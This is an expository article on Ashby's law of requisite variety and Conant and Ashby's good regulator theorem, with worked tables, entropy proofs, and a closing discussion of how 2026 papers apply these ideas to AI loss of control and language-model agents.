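# Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety and the Good Regulator Theorem as Limits on Control

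## Regulators, disturbances and variety

The law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem are two results in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Both set limits on what a controller can achieve. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law in 1956. It states that a controller can cancel disturbances only as far as its range of responses allows. Ashby and Roger Conant, of the University of Illinois, published the theorem in 1970. It states that the simplest of the best possible controllers must be a model of the thing it controls. Both results apply to any controller that meets their assumptions, whether it is a thermostat or a nervous system.

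Ashby (1903–1972) came to the subject from medicine. According to his 1972 *Autobiography*, he worked as a clinical psychiatrist for the London County Council from 1930 to 1936 and directed research at Barnwood House, a hospital in Gloucester, from 1947 to 1959. In 1948, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby*, he successfully tested the homeostat, an electromechanical device that could adapt its own behaviour. The law followed in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), where he said he wanted to work out which principles to follow in restoring a sick organism to normal function. He found the law while studying regulation in biology, and only afterwards connected it with a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much noise a correction channel can remove. He explained the connection in a 1958 paper, *Requisite variety and its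 implications for the control of complex systems*.

Ashby held a professorship at Illinois from 1961 to 1970. His 1956 book influenced the work of Conant, who published a paper in 1969 on the information that regulation requires. That paper suggested to both men that modelling might be a necessary part of regulating, and they argued the point in Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Conant also edited Ashby's papers after his death, as *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981). In *Requisite Complexity*, the physicist James Crutchfield reworked the 1970 argument using newer information theory and dynamics. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* describes Ashby's law as "a very simple theorem of information theory, but one with truly profound consequences".

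### The water bath

Ashby's first worked case of regulation is a water bath with a thermostat, meant to keep the water between 36 and 37 °C. A disturbance (D) is an outside event that would push the system out of the wanted range if nothing responded, such as cold water pouring in, a cold draught, or a cold object dropped into the bath. The regulator (R) is whatever responds to disturbances to keep the system within that range, here the thermostat and its heater. R also stands for the set of responses available to the regulator. The outcome (E), which Conant and Ashby later called Z, is the temperature that results from the disturbance and the response together. The goal set is the set of acceptable outcomes, here the temperatures from 36 to 37 °C.

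In the bath, the volume of water, the power of the heater and the rate at which heat escapes determine which outcome follows from a given disturbance and response. Ashby wrote this kind of relationship as a table, which he explained with a game between two players, D and R. D moves first by choosing a row. R sees the row and then chooses a column, and the letter where they cross is the outcome.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
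|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose the goal set contains only *a*. In the bath example, the rows could be the cold water, the draught and the cold object, the columns could be three heater settings, and *a* could be a temperature within range. R can always get *a* by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If the goal changed to *b* or *c*, a different rule of the same kind would work, so this table gives R complete control.

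Ashby's next table, with five rows, four columns and four possible targets, is less favorable to R. R can force an *a* every time, but can force a *b* only against some of D's moves and can never get a *c*, because no *c* appears in the table. Having many responses is therefore not enough, because they must also suit the regulator's world. Ashby treated the table as that world, the part of the situation that a would-be regulator must take as given.

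R's winning rule also illustrates what the 1970 theorem means by a model, which is a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's responses. The mapping fixes one response for each state, much as the rule fixes one Greek letter for each number. This is a much weaker sense of the word than most people have in mind, since the regulator does not have to contain a picture of the system or predict what the system will do next. Later theorems use "model" in stronger senses, which differ from one another.

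The game assumes that R knows D's move before replying, but real controllers often lack this information. Engineers distinguish closed-loop control, which uses information about the current state of the system, from open-loop control, which does not. A thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the temperature of the water. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it delivers the same heat at the same hour even if someone has just emptied a bucket of cold water into the bath.

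### Counting in bits

Ashby used variety (V), the number of distinguishable states that something can take, as a common measure for comparing a regulator's responses with the disturbances it faces. Variety depends on both the apparatus and the observer. For example, a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, has 64 settings for someone who can tell the arms apart, but only 36 for a distant observer who cannot. Anyone counting disturbances therefore has to decide first which differences between them to count, and that decision can change the total a great deal.

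Ashby usually gave variety in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. Two possibilities make 1 bit, four make 2, eight make 3, and a pack of 52 cards makes 5.7. Logarithms are convenient because independent varieties add. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick but cannot sex them, and his wife can tell only their sex. He contributes 3 bits and she contributes 1, so together they can sort the chicks into sixteen classes, or 4 bits.

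Variety takes no account of how often each state occurs. Shannon's entropy (H) does. It measures uncertainty in bits by averaging over the states, each weighted by its probability *p*:

H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

If eight disturbances are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/8 and the entropy is 3 bits, the same as the variety. If instead one of them occurs half the time and the other seven are equally likely, the variety is still 3 bits, but the entropy falls to about 2.4 because the next disturbance is easier to guess. Entropy equals variety only when all states are equally likely, and is lower otherwise.

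Mutual information (I) is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the earlier example of eight equally likely disturbances, numbered 1 to 8, the uncertainty is 3 bits. A sensor that can only distinguish 1–4 from 5–8 narrows the possibilities to four, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so it provides 1 bit of information. A second sensor that makes the same split would add no information.

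Errors destroy more information than their frequency suggests. Ashby borrowed an example from Shannon in which a line carries equally likely 0s and 1s, and ten symbols in every thousand arrive wrong. Although 99 per cent of the symbols are correct, only 0.919 bits per symbol get through out of 1. The share of correct symbols overstates the information received. If the line were cut and the receiver tossed a coin for each symbol, about half would be right, but no information would have passed. A regulator with a slightly faulty sensor likewise receives less information than its rate of correct readings implies.

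With these measures Ashby could state the law as an inequality. For tables in which a regulator that never changes its move would let every difference between disturbances through to the outcome, the variety of outcomes can be no smaller than the variety of disturbances less the variety of responses:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

If a regulator has two possible responses to eight possible disturbances, at least four different outcomes remain (3 − 1 = 2 bits of variety), whichever responses it chooses. The proof is a short argument about the rows and columns of the table of outcomes.

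Many situations are easier to regulate than this because some disturbances have the same effect. In Ashby's table with five rows, a player who always answers α gets only three different outcomes from D's five moves. Buffering (K) is the disturbance, in bits, that the situation absorbs even when the regulator does nothing, and it is also subtracted on the right-hand side of the inequality. Suppose that thick insulation round the bath makes the eight disturbances equivalent in pairs, so that draughts 1 and 2, for example, have the same effect. K is then 1 bit, and the same two responses might reduce the outcomes to two.

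### Regulation as a barrier to information

Ashby concluded from this that good regulation keeps information about disturbances out of the thing being regulated. He imagined a buyer who tests two water baths for a day each against similar disturbances, then compares their temperature records. One record rises and falls, so the buyer could work out from it when the cold came. The other is almost flat, and the buyer prefers that bath because its record carries no trace of what happened. Similarly, an air conditioner is failing if someone in a room with the blinds drawn can tell from the room's warmth that the day outside is getting hotter.

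A perfect regulator reduces the mutual information between disturbance and outcome to zero. The Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* contrasts this with communication, since a telephone engineer wants as much variety as possible to get from one end to the other, while a designer of regulators wants as little as possible to get through. Blocking information is not enough, because a bath stuck at 20 °C would also have a constant temperature, even if that were the wrong one. Ashby therefore required the outcome to stay within close limits and those limits to be the ones somebody wants.

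Ashby described two extreme ways of blocking disturbances. One is a passive block, such as a tortoise's shell, which reduces a great variety of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. It is a fixed barrier that works without sensing the disturbances. He put tree bark, seal blubber and the human skull in the same class. The other extreme is a fencer in a duel who wears no armour and relies on parrying. The fencer has to watch the opponent for every available sign of the next thrust and meet it with a movement as complex as the attack. If this succeeds, the fencer's blood volume after the duel is about the same as it would have been without one.

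The fencer and the tortoise protect the same thing but have very different needs. The fencer depends on eyes and training, and the law applies directly to this defence because each new thrust may call for a new parry. The tortoise needs no information about the bite. Ashby said that the various ways of blocking prove on closer examination to be fundamentally the same, but he devoted the following chapters to active defence. He also used the difference to explain why animals with so much to fear have sensitive skins and curious minds. Variety is a threat when it reaches the organs directly, but the regulator can use the variety it receives to cancel the rest.

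### Making the surroundings less varied

A regulator that faces more disturbances than it can counter might acquire more responses or better sensors. It might also shrink the environment's variety by acting on its surroundings so that fewer distinct disturbances arise or get through. For example, the owner of the water bath could shut the window or forbid anyone to put cold objects in the water.

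Ashby gave an example, though he used it to explain communication. A prisoner's wife asks to send him a cup of coffee, and the warder suspects that the couple have agreed on a code. Sugar or no sugar might carry the message, so he adds plenty of sugar and tells the prisoner he has done so. A spoon might carry it, so he takes the spoon away and tells the prisoner that regulations forbid spoons. Tea instead of coffee is impossible, since the canteen has only coffee at that hour. In each case only one possibility is left, so no message can pass. The warder did not have to learn which signal the couple had chosen, but he did have to think of the signals they might use.

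The formal theory allows this kind of move but covers it only briefly. Ashby wrote that the environment "cannot just be abolished, but can usually be manipulated", then asked what form a regulator should take when the environment is given. His two results describe a controller that takes the world as it is. This leaves open how they apply when the controller can change the world first, and whether it can make something less varied when that thing is too varied to predict or counter.

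On one view, the limits apply to every controller, because the law concerns which arrangements of a table are possible, and no new device can change that. Critics reply that the proofs show less than their titles suggest, especially the 1970 proof, in which something very slight can count as a "model". Others argue that simplifying the environment avoids the limits, because a disturbance that never arises needs neither a response nor a prediction. Their opponents reply that simplifying the environment is itself an act of regulation, which also requires enough responses and information.

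## The case that requisite variety limits every controller

The claim that the law of requisite variety limits every controller rests on a count of rows and columns, which Ashby made in chapter 11 of his 1956 book using the game between D and R. The argument does not depend on what R is made of, so it holds for a thermostat, a nervous system or a government, provided that the situation fits the game's table.

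### Rows and columns

If one column of the table holds the same outcome in every row, R can keep the outcome constant by always playing that column, whatever D does. To exclude such easy cases, Ashby considered only tables in which no column repeats an outcome. In these tables, R can keep the outcome constant only by answering each disturbance with a different move.

Suppose such a table has r rows and c columns, and R settles on one cell in each row. A given outcome occurs at most once in each column, so R can use it in at most c rows. If R's choices yield m different outcomes, these can cover at most m × c rows between them. R has to cover all r rows, so m × c ≥ r, which gives

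m ≥ r/c

Ashby reached the same result by considering R's choice in each row of the table in turn. With luck, R can get the same letter in each of the first c rows by choosing a different column each time. In the next row, R must reuse a column, which cannot supply that letter again, so a new letter must appear. Ashby assumed the arrangement of letters most favorable to R because he wanted only the minimum number of outcomes.

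His own example, with nine disturbances and three responses, shows why that assumption matters. The last column below, which is not in his table, gives the outcomes of one choice of responses that produces as few distinct outcomes as possible.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ | Outcome of a best play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | k |
| 2 | k | e | f | k |
| 3 | m | k | a | k |
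| 4 | b | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | q | c | c |
| 6 | h | h | m | h |
| 7 | j | d | d | j |
| 8 | a | p | j | j |
| 9 | l | n | h | h |

No letter repeats within any of R's three columns, so the theorem applies and gives a lower bound of 9/3, or three outcomes, but R cannot reach it. Row 1 contains only f and k, row 4 only b, row 5 only c and q, row 7 only d and j, and row 9 only h, l and n. No two of these rows share a letter, so they produce five different outcomes whatever R does. The last column shows that R can achieve five.

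Ashby's text stops at row 4, the first row that requires a second letter. In the strategy he sketched, R answers 9 with α, which gives l. No other row contains l, so this strategy produces at least six outcomes, twice the minimum of three. R could reach that minimum in other tables of the same size. For example, rows 1 to 3 could hold the same three letters in rotated order, rows 4 to 6 another three, and rows 7 to 9 three more.

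The ratio r/c is therefore a lower bound on the number of outcomes. A regulator with three responses to nine disturbances cannot reduce the outcomes below three, and how many more it leaves depends on how well its responses suit the disturbances. The ratio doesn't measure that fit, so predictions based on it would usually be too optimistic.

The count also leaves out which outcomes are acceptable. If the goal set contains g outcomes, R can stay inside it only if g is at least r/c, so R needs at least r/g responses. Ashby's simplest case is a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance. To bring every negative to the same density and sharpness (one acceptable outcome), the camera needs at least twenty settings. If the photographer would accept either of two results, ten settings might be enough. A wider tolerance can therefore make up for fewer responses, and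 vice versa, which is one reason loose goals are easier to meet.

### The same limit in bits

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R). In the table above, D's variety is 3.17 bits and R's is 1.58, so E's variety must be at least 1.58 bits. The five outcomes that R can actually reach amount to 2.32 bits. Doubling the number of responses lowers the minimum by one bit, which at best halves the number of outcomes, an effect Ashby summarized as "variety can destroy variety".

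To show that the law was more than a by-product of drawing tables, he proved it again with Shannon's entropy, for the case where disturbances arrive in an endless stream. The proof uses conditional entropy. H(E|R) is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once one knows R's move, averaged over R's moves. The ban on repeated letters becomes the condition

H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R)

In words, an observer who knows R's move is at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance. Any table with no repeated outcome within a column meets this condition, because an observer who knows the column can infer the disturbance from the outcome and the outcome from the disturbance.

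The proof then takes three steps:

1. H(E) ≥ H(E|R), because learning R's move cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain.
2. H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), by the condition.
3. H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R), by the definition of mutual information.

Together they give

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

Ashby's derivation was slightly longer. He wrote the joint entropy of D and R in two ways, H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), then replaced H(D|R) with H(E|R) to get H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). The two results are the same because I(D;R) equals H(R) − H(R|D). (At least one electronic copy of the book has H(E|D) instead of H(R|D) in the last line, which does not follow from the lines before it.) Ashby added that the lower bound is smallest when H(R|D) is zero, meaning that the disturbance completely determines R's move. In that case I(D;R) equals H(R), and the bound is H(D) − H(R), the same form as in the table version.

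The entropy form is stricter than the table form because it counts only R's information about the disturbances, not the number of moves available to R. A regulator that picks among eight settings at random has 3 bits of entropy, but its mutual information with the disturbances is zero, so it removes no entropy from the outcome. A regulator that relies on the sensor described earlier, which provides 1 bit about eight equally likely disturbances, leaves at least 2 bits in the outcome even if it has a hundred heaters.

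The entropy form of the law gives less weight to rare disturbances. In the earlier case of eight disturbances, one of which occurs half the time, H(D) is about 2.4 bits. A regulator with two responses then cannot reduce outcome entropy below about 1.4 bits, while the table version still requires at least four distinct outcomes, or 2 bits of variety. The two limits are consistent because some of the four outcomes may occur only rarely. A regulator can therefore perform well on average and still be unable to counter a rare disturbance.

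### What the surroundings absorb

Few real situations meet the ban on repeats exactly, and Ashby relaxed it. Suppose that an outcome can occur up to k times in a column. R can then use it in up to k × c rows, and the same count gives m ≥ r/(k × c), or in bits V(E) ≥ V(D) − log k − V(R). In the entropy version, buffering (K) is the number of bits by which the condition may fall short, so that H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K. Only the second step of the proof changes, and the result becomes

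H(E) ≥ H(D) − K − I(D;R)

For example, in his table with five rows and four columns, column γ gives *a* against D's first four moves and *b* against the fifth, while column β gives *a* against the fifth. R can therefore hold the outcome at *a* against all five disturbances with just two moves, γ and β. The formula that ignores buffering gives a minimum of 5/2, which rounds up to three outcomes. But *a* occurs four times in column γ, so k is 4, and the corrected minimum is 5/8, which rounds up to one outcome.

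With K included, the law covers every controller, because K can take whatever value makes up the shortfall. But drawing a conclusion about a particular controller requires knowing how large K is, and that can depend on which move R holds while it does nothing. In the five-row table, a constant α leaves three outcomes and a constant γ leaves two. Where K is nearly as large as H(D), as it might be for a very well insulated bath, the law allows a crude heater to regulate almost perfectly. Ashby acknowledged that the surroundings occasionally block enough variety for an organism to survive without any regulator, but he thought something further was usually necessary.

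### The regulator as a channel

The quantity I(D;R) also links the law to communication theory. Information about a disturbance has to reach R through some channel, and every channel has a capacity, the greatest rate in bits at which it can carry information reliably. Ashby concluded that R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

Ashby matched the law of requisite variety point for point with Theorem 10 in Shannon's theory. The theorem states that when noise corrupts a message, a correction channel can remove no more noise than the amount of information it can carry. The noise corresponds to Ashby's disturbance, and the correction channel corresponds to his regulator. The message has zero entropy in Ashby's case, because a regulator only has to "transmit" constancy.

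Shannon's faulty line gets ten symbols wrong in every thousand, which leaves the receiver missing 0.081 bits of information per symbol. A correction channel therefore has to supply about 81 bits per thousand symbols. It needs many more than ten bits because it has to indicate which ten symbols are wrong. Ashby reported Shannon's result that this much extra capacity, with a suitable code, can make the remaining errors as rare as one likes, though with some delay.

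Two of Ashby's exercises apply the idea to a general facing ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in all. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day in a code worth 2 bits per letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of what complete regulation would require. Even with perfect intelligence, he could dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Because information has to reach him and then go out as orders, the stage with the smaller capacity limits his control.

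Another exercise estimates the disturbances a ship faces from the capacity of its controls. A ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which together make about 6.3 bits per second. Ships normally stay under control with this capacity, so the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten them should normally amount to no more than that. The estimate excludes disturbances that the ship absorbs by itself, such as the many gusts that a heavy hull withstands without any movement of the wheel.

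Ashby extended the result from regulation to control, where someone also chooses the target. A controller C gives the orders and a regulator R carries them out. If R can cancel every disturbance, C can obtain any outcome it chooses, so control depends on regulation. In one exercise, C must send 20 bits per second through to the outcome while a source of disturbance produces 5. Buffering absorbs 3 of those 5, so only 2 would reach the outcome if R did nothing. The link from C to R therefore needs a capacity of at least 20 bits per second, and the link from the disturbance to R needs at least 2.

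### Why no invention overturns it

Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", and compared it with the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. The limit comes from the ways letters can fill a rectangle, so it does not depend on the properties of matter or the state of electronics. Stating the law as "no machine can …" wrongly suggests that a cleverer machine might someday succeed. A new circuit may give R more columns or better information about the rows, and the inequality then allows R to do more, but R still cannot get fewer outcomes than the rows and columns permit.

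This is correct, and it is the strongest reason for thinking that the law applies to machines nobody has built yet. But the theorem is conditional on the table, and as Ashby said, experiments provide the tables. The number of disturbances, whether two of them lead to the same outcome, and how much the surroundings absorb are matters of fact. An engineer who says that a certain controller must fail for lack of variety is therefore relying on measurements as well as a theorem, and the measurements can be wrong.

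Ashby spent the last part of his chapter arguing that a simple grid can represent many real control problems. A cyclist dealing with traffic and gusts at once faces one disturbance with two components. A signalman with several trains in his section also faces one disturbance, the whole pattern of arrivals. His outcomes are patterns of trains moving away, and the acceptable ones have no collisions. A thermostat that must usually keep the temperature between 36 and 37 °C, and return it there within a minute if something displaces it by 10 degrees, has a single goal with two parts. The grid also covers pursuit. A searchlight following an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles, but the regulated outcome is the angle between the beam and the aircraft, which stays at zero.

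Ashby treated noise in the apparatus the same way. If variations in the mains voltage affect a machine, he counted the voltage as part of D. Suppose the voltage is either high or low, and this changes every outcome without creating any repeats in a column. Nine disturbances then become eighteen, and with three responses the smallest achievable number of outcomes rises from three to six. Counting noise as part of D fits it into the table but does not make the problem any easier, and Ashby warned that nobody should expect noise to vanish through "merely thinking differently about it".

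### The dictator and his delegates

Ashby thought the law trivial in small cases and useful in very large ones. By the law, he wrote, Hitler's power of regulation over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though people commonly said his control was total. He added that the statement's chief virtue was its exactness, and that the future would have to test it.

The general's exercise suggests what he had in mind. Someone who dictates orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day issues 360,000 bits. Spread over some seventy million people, that is about one two-hundredth of a bit per person per day, which is too little to control the details of their lives.

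One reply is that a dictator does not act alone. Police, officials and party members watch the population and respond to what they see, mostly without asking him. If they belong to the regulator, R is the whole apparatus, which can observe and do far more than one man can. The law still holds for this larger R, but its capacity is no longer one man-power. Ashby wrote in the preface to his own book that hierarchies of regulators can be built and can amplify regulation, which supports this reply. A dictator may also want only a few things from most people, such as that they pay taxes and do not rebel, in which case most of what they do is not a disturbance.

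Both positions are right, but about different regulators. The apparatus can regulate a country to a degree that one man cannot. The dictator's own contribution remains small, because officials acting without instructions rely on their own information and aims. If those aims differ from his, the apparatus may regulate very effectively for something he did not want. The only part of Ashby's statement that the future could test was therefore his decision to draw the boundary of R around one man, since the theorem, by his own account, needed no test.

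### Requisite variety and AI in 2026

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with delegates as a trade-off between variety and alignment. A delivery company that gives its drivers more discretion gains flexibility but also gives them more ways to work against its goals. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This takes requisite variety, the ability to change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole.

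They distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do in operation. A heating system powerful enough for a blizzard, but configured never to run at full power, has more intrinsic than effective variety. They take the law to concern effective variety, which fits the table proof, since columns that R never plays cannot reduce the number of outcomes. The entropy proof is narrower still, because only responses that vary with the disturbance count.

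Some of their other examples use the word "variety" too loosely. They treat a heater too weak for a blizzard and a fire hose too short to reach the fire as cases of insufficient variety. In the table, these are rows that contain no acceptable outcome, and the theorem doesn't explain why. A heater with a hundred settings between 0 and 1 kilowatt has far more variety than one that is either off or running at 10 kilowatts, but only the second might keep a house warm in a blizzard. Their thermostat that takes a reading once a year is a better example, because its channel delivers too few bits to keep up with changes in the weather.

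Chin and colleagues argue that AI can weaken people's control by reducing the variety of their responses. They cite three randomised trials in which participants worked on fraction problems or reading passages with an AI assistant, then lost it without warning. On the fractions, these participants solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. Those who lost the assistant also gave up on more problems, so the result may reflect lost persistence as much as lost skill, and neither directly measures variety.

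Their case of Klarna, a payments company, is closer to the theorem. Klarna's AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with a human average that the company put at eleven. Klarna cut back on hiring, service on unusual cases deteriorated, and the chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far. Routine queries dominate any average, so a system that handles them well will look like a good regulator even if there are other kinds of query it cannot answer. The case does not show how much of the decline came from the assistant's limits and how much from having fewer staff.

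AI can also add variety to people's surroundings without changing their abilities. Courts receive fabricated evidence that takes little effort to generate and a great deal to check, and journals receive large numbers of machine-written submissions. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control in this way even though no AI gains any.

The channel form of the law supports this, with a qualification. A court that can examine a fixed amount of evidence a day has a fixed capacity, and if the evidence carries more information than that, some of the difference between true and false evidence will reach the verdicts. But a thousand copies of one forgery add almost nothing to H(D), because a single finding disposes of them all. A thousand different forgeries add much more, and producing them used to take a thousand pieces of work. The argument also requires that unexamined material would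 affect the result, which excludes a fake paper that nobody reads, because the surroundings absorb that disturbance.

They leave both this requirement and the ban on repeated outcomes out of their statement of the law, which is that a system's effective variety must meet the variety of its environment. Taken literally, that would make control impossible almost everywhere. They accept something like this when they write that no system has enough variety for every possible disturbance, so absolute control does not exist. Yet companies and governments achieve many of their goals, partly because K is large and most of what happens around them doesn't affect those goals.

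When discussing humanity as a whole, Chin and colleagues use variety to mean diversity. They worry that three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the market for businesses' access to large language models by late 2025. Entropy makes this worry precise. If ten institutions rely on the same model and therefore always respond alike, their joint responses have no more entropy than the responses of one.

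Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply the law to agents, meaning programs in which a language model perceives, reasons and acts through software tools over many steps. They call their approach "agent cybernetics" and state as a theorem that a regulator R can completely control a system E only if V(R) ≥ V(E), and that the regulated output has a variety of at least V(E) − V(R). Ashby uses E for the outcome, so in his notation the requirement is V(R) ≥ V(D).

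Wang and colleagues give no condition on repeated outcomes and no term for buffering, and their theorem is false without one or the other. Ashby's five-row table is a counterexample. Two moves (1 bit) hold the outcome constant against five disturbances (2.32 bits), although the theorem requires the output to have at least 1.32 bits of entropy. Wang and colleagues also state the limit in terms of channel capacity, with the output's entropy at least H(E) minus the capacity, and this version needs the same correction.

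For agents, they require min(V(O), V(I)) ≥ V(W), where V(O) is the variety of the agent's possible outputs, V(I) that of its distinguishable internal states, and V(W) that of its environment. Using the smaller of V(O) and V(I) is sound, as the general's case shows. Information about the environment has to pass through the agent's internal states and then out through its actions, so the narrower of the two limits the whole process. V(W) is the weak part of the inequality. An agent's environment can take vastly more states than the agent can, yet agents do finish tasks, because most of those differences don't matter to the task. The inequality doesn't specify which differences to count.

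This objection weakens their theorem more than their practical advice. They argue that an agent with only text-editing tools cannot resolve software dependencies or manage a build system, however capable the underlying model is. They also observe that a small set of tools can yield more variety than a large one if the agent can combine them. Ten tools used in sequences of three allow 1,000 sequences, or about 10 bits, while a hundred tools used one at a time allow about 6.6 bits. Combining tools expands what an agent can do, but it does not ensure that any of the sequences produces the wanted result. They report no measurements of variety for any agent, so they use the law to diagnose agents' limitations but do not test it.

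Their requirement on internal states follows partly from the law, because enough bits about the disturbance have to pass through the agent before it can respond. They go further by saying that those states include a world model, a compact representation of the environment that the agent can use to simulate its actions. The proofs in Ashby's chapter do not require one. R only has to respond differently where the table requires it. In 1970, Conant and Ashby took up the question of whether a good regulator must also be a model of its system.

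## The case that a good regulator must model its system

By 1970 people were building models of many of the systems they hoped to control. Conant and Ashby mention the air traffic around New York, the hormone balance of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banking centres. Nobody had shown that these models were necessary, so a sponsor could always dismiss one as a waste of time and choose another method. Conant and Ashby set out to prove that a good regulator has to be a model of its system, which would make modelling a requirement rather than an option. Someone designing a regulator for an airport would then know to start by modelling the airport.

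Many people had suggested that the brain might work by building models of its environment. Conant and Ashby argued that if regulation requires a model, then the brain, which regulates its owner's survival, must have one, and neurophysiologists would know what to look for. They hoped this would provide the basis for "a theoretical neurology". Two centuries earlier, they wrote, people had assumed that whatever the heart did was right. Engineers have since learned what a pump ought to do and can measure how efficiently the heart does it, and a theory of regulation might supply a similar standard for the brain.

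### System, responses and outcomes

Conant and Ashby took their set-up from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950). It adds a fifth set, S, to the disturbances (D), responses (R), outcomes and goal set of Ashby's 1956 game. S contains the events in the rest of the system. At an airport, for example, D includes snow, mechanical emergencies and changes in demand, S includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, and R contains the events in the control tower. The disturbance acts on S, and the outcome depends on S and R.

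Another of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The hunter is a good regulator if the shot hits the bird regardless of the bird's angle of flight, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture. S covers the movement of the bird and the gun, while R covers only what happens in the hunter's brain. The scheme does not require linear relationships, continuous change or even a numerical scale. It also covers regulators with memory, because events may depend on earlier ones.

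For the theorem, Conant and Ashby defined a regulator's success as making the entropy of the outcomes, H(E), as low as possible, rather than keeping outcomes within a goal set. They preferred entropy to an average error because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. But minimal entropy ensures only that the outcome is steady, whereas in 1956 Ashby had also required it to be the wanted one.

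The following table, with three equally likely states of the system and two possible responses, is small enough to check by hand.

| State of the system | R plays a | R plays b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y |
| 2 | y | x |
| 3 | x | x |

The best regulator chooses response a in state 1, b in state 2 and either one in state 3. The outcome is then always x, so H(E) is zero. A regulator that cannot sense the state gets y a third of the time, whichever response it chooses, so its H(E) is 0.92 bits.

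### The theorem and its proof

Conant and Ashby describe a regulator by the probabilities p(R|S), the chance of each response in each state. For example, a regulator might always respond to state 2 with b but choose between two responses with equal probability in state 1. Together with p(S), the probabilities of the states, these numbers determine how often each outcome occurs, and therefore H(E). A regulator is optimal if it makes H(E) as low as the table and p(S) allow.

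According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response for each state of the system, given by a mapping h from the states S to the responses R. Conant and Ashby count this as modelling because the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

Most of the proof is a lemma that, in an optimal regulator, all the responses with a positive probability in a given state lead to the same outcome. To prove it, Conant and Ashby suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response in a certain state and sometimes another, with different outcomes. The regulator could then shift some probability from one response to the other in that state alone, making one outcome more likely and the other less likely by the same amount. If the shift goes towards the outcome that was already more likely overall, entropy falls, so the regulator was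 not optimal.

In the three-state example, suppose the regulator tosses a coin to choose between a and b in state 1 but plays correctly in the other two. The outcome is x five times in six and y once in six, so the entropy H(E) is 0.65 bits. Raising the chance of a in state 1 from a half to three quarters reduces y to one time in twelve and entropy to 0.41 bits. Lowering it to a quarter makes y more common and raises entropy to 0.81 bits. The regulator does best by always playing a in state 1, which reduces H(E) to zero.

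The same thing happens in any table. Let the two outcomes have probabilities p and q, with p at least as large as q, and move an amount t from the second to the first. The entropy then changes at the rate

log₂((q − t)/(p + t))

The fraction is less than 1 when t is positive, so its logarithm is negative and entropy falls. If p and q start equal, a shift in either direction lowers entropy. A regulator therefore never gains by mixing responses that have different results.

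The lemma still permits mixing responses that have the same result, as in state 3, where choosing between a and b by coin toss always gives x. In the second step, Conant and Ashby remove this freedom by picking one of the responses in use for each state and giving it a probability of 1 and the others 0. This changes no outcomes, so H(E) stays at its minimum, and the regulator becomes a mapping from states to responses. They call this the simplest optimal regulator "in an obvious sense".

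"Simplest" here means free of chance, and a regulator free of chance can carry more information about the system than one that acts partly at random. If the regulator tosses a coin in state 3, its responses carry 0.67 bits of information about the state. If its response there is fixed, they carry 0.92 bits, because response b then occurs only in state 2, and response a leaves states 1 and 3 equally likely. Someone who wanted the regulator to sense and transmit as little as possible would therefore prefer the coin.

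Conant and Ashby's proof establishes that at least one of the best regulators is always a mapping. They acknowledged that regulators that make unnecessary random choices can be just as successful without being models, but dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex". Their title, which begins with "Every", is therefore too strong, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*.

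That weaker result still helps a designer, who can look for the best regulator among mappings alone. The example has two possible responses to each of three states, which gives eight mappings, and two of the eight reduce entropy to zero. Without the theorem, a designer would also have to consider every possible probability for every response. The search can still be very long, because twenty states and five responses give about 95 trillion mappings and the proof gives no method for finding the best one quickly.

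### What the proof assumes

The abstract describes the conditions as "very broad", and they are broad in that the table can have any entries and the states can have any probabilities. But the proof assumes that the state and the response together determine the outcome exactly, so it does not cover a table in which response a in state 1 sometimes gives x and sometimes y, by chance. The designer can sometimes fix this by counting the source of the randomness as part of S, much as Ashby counted variations in the mains voltage as part of D.

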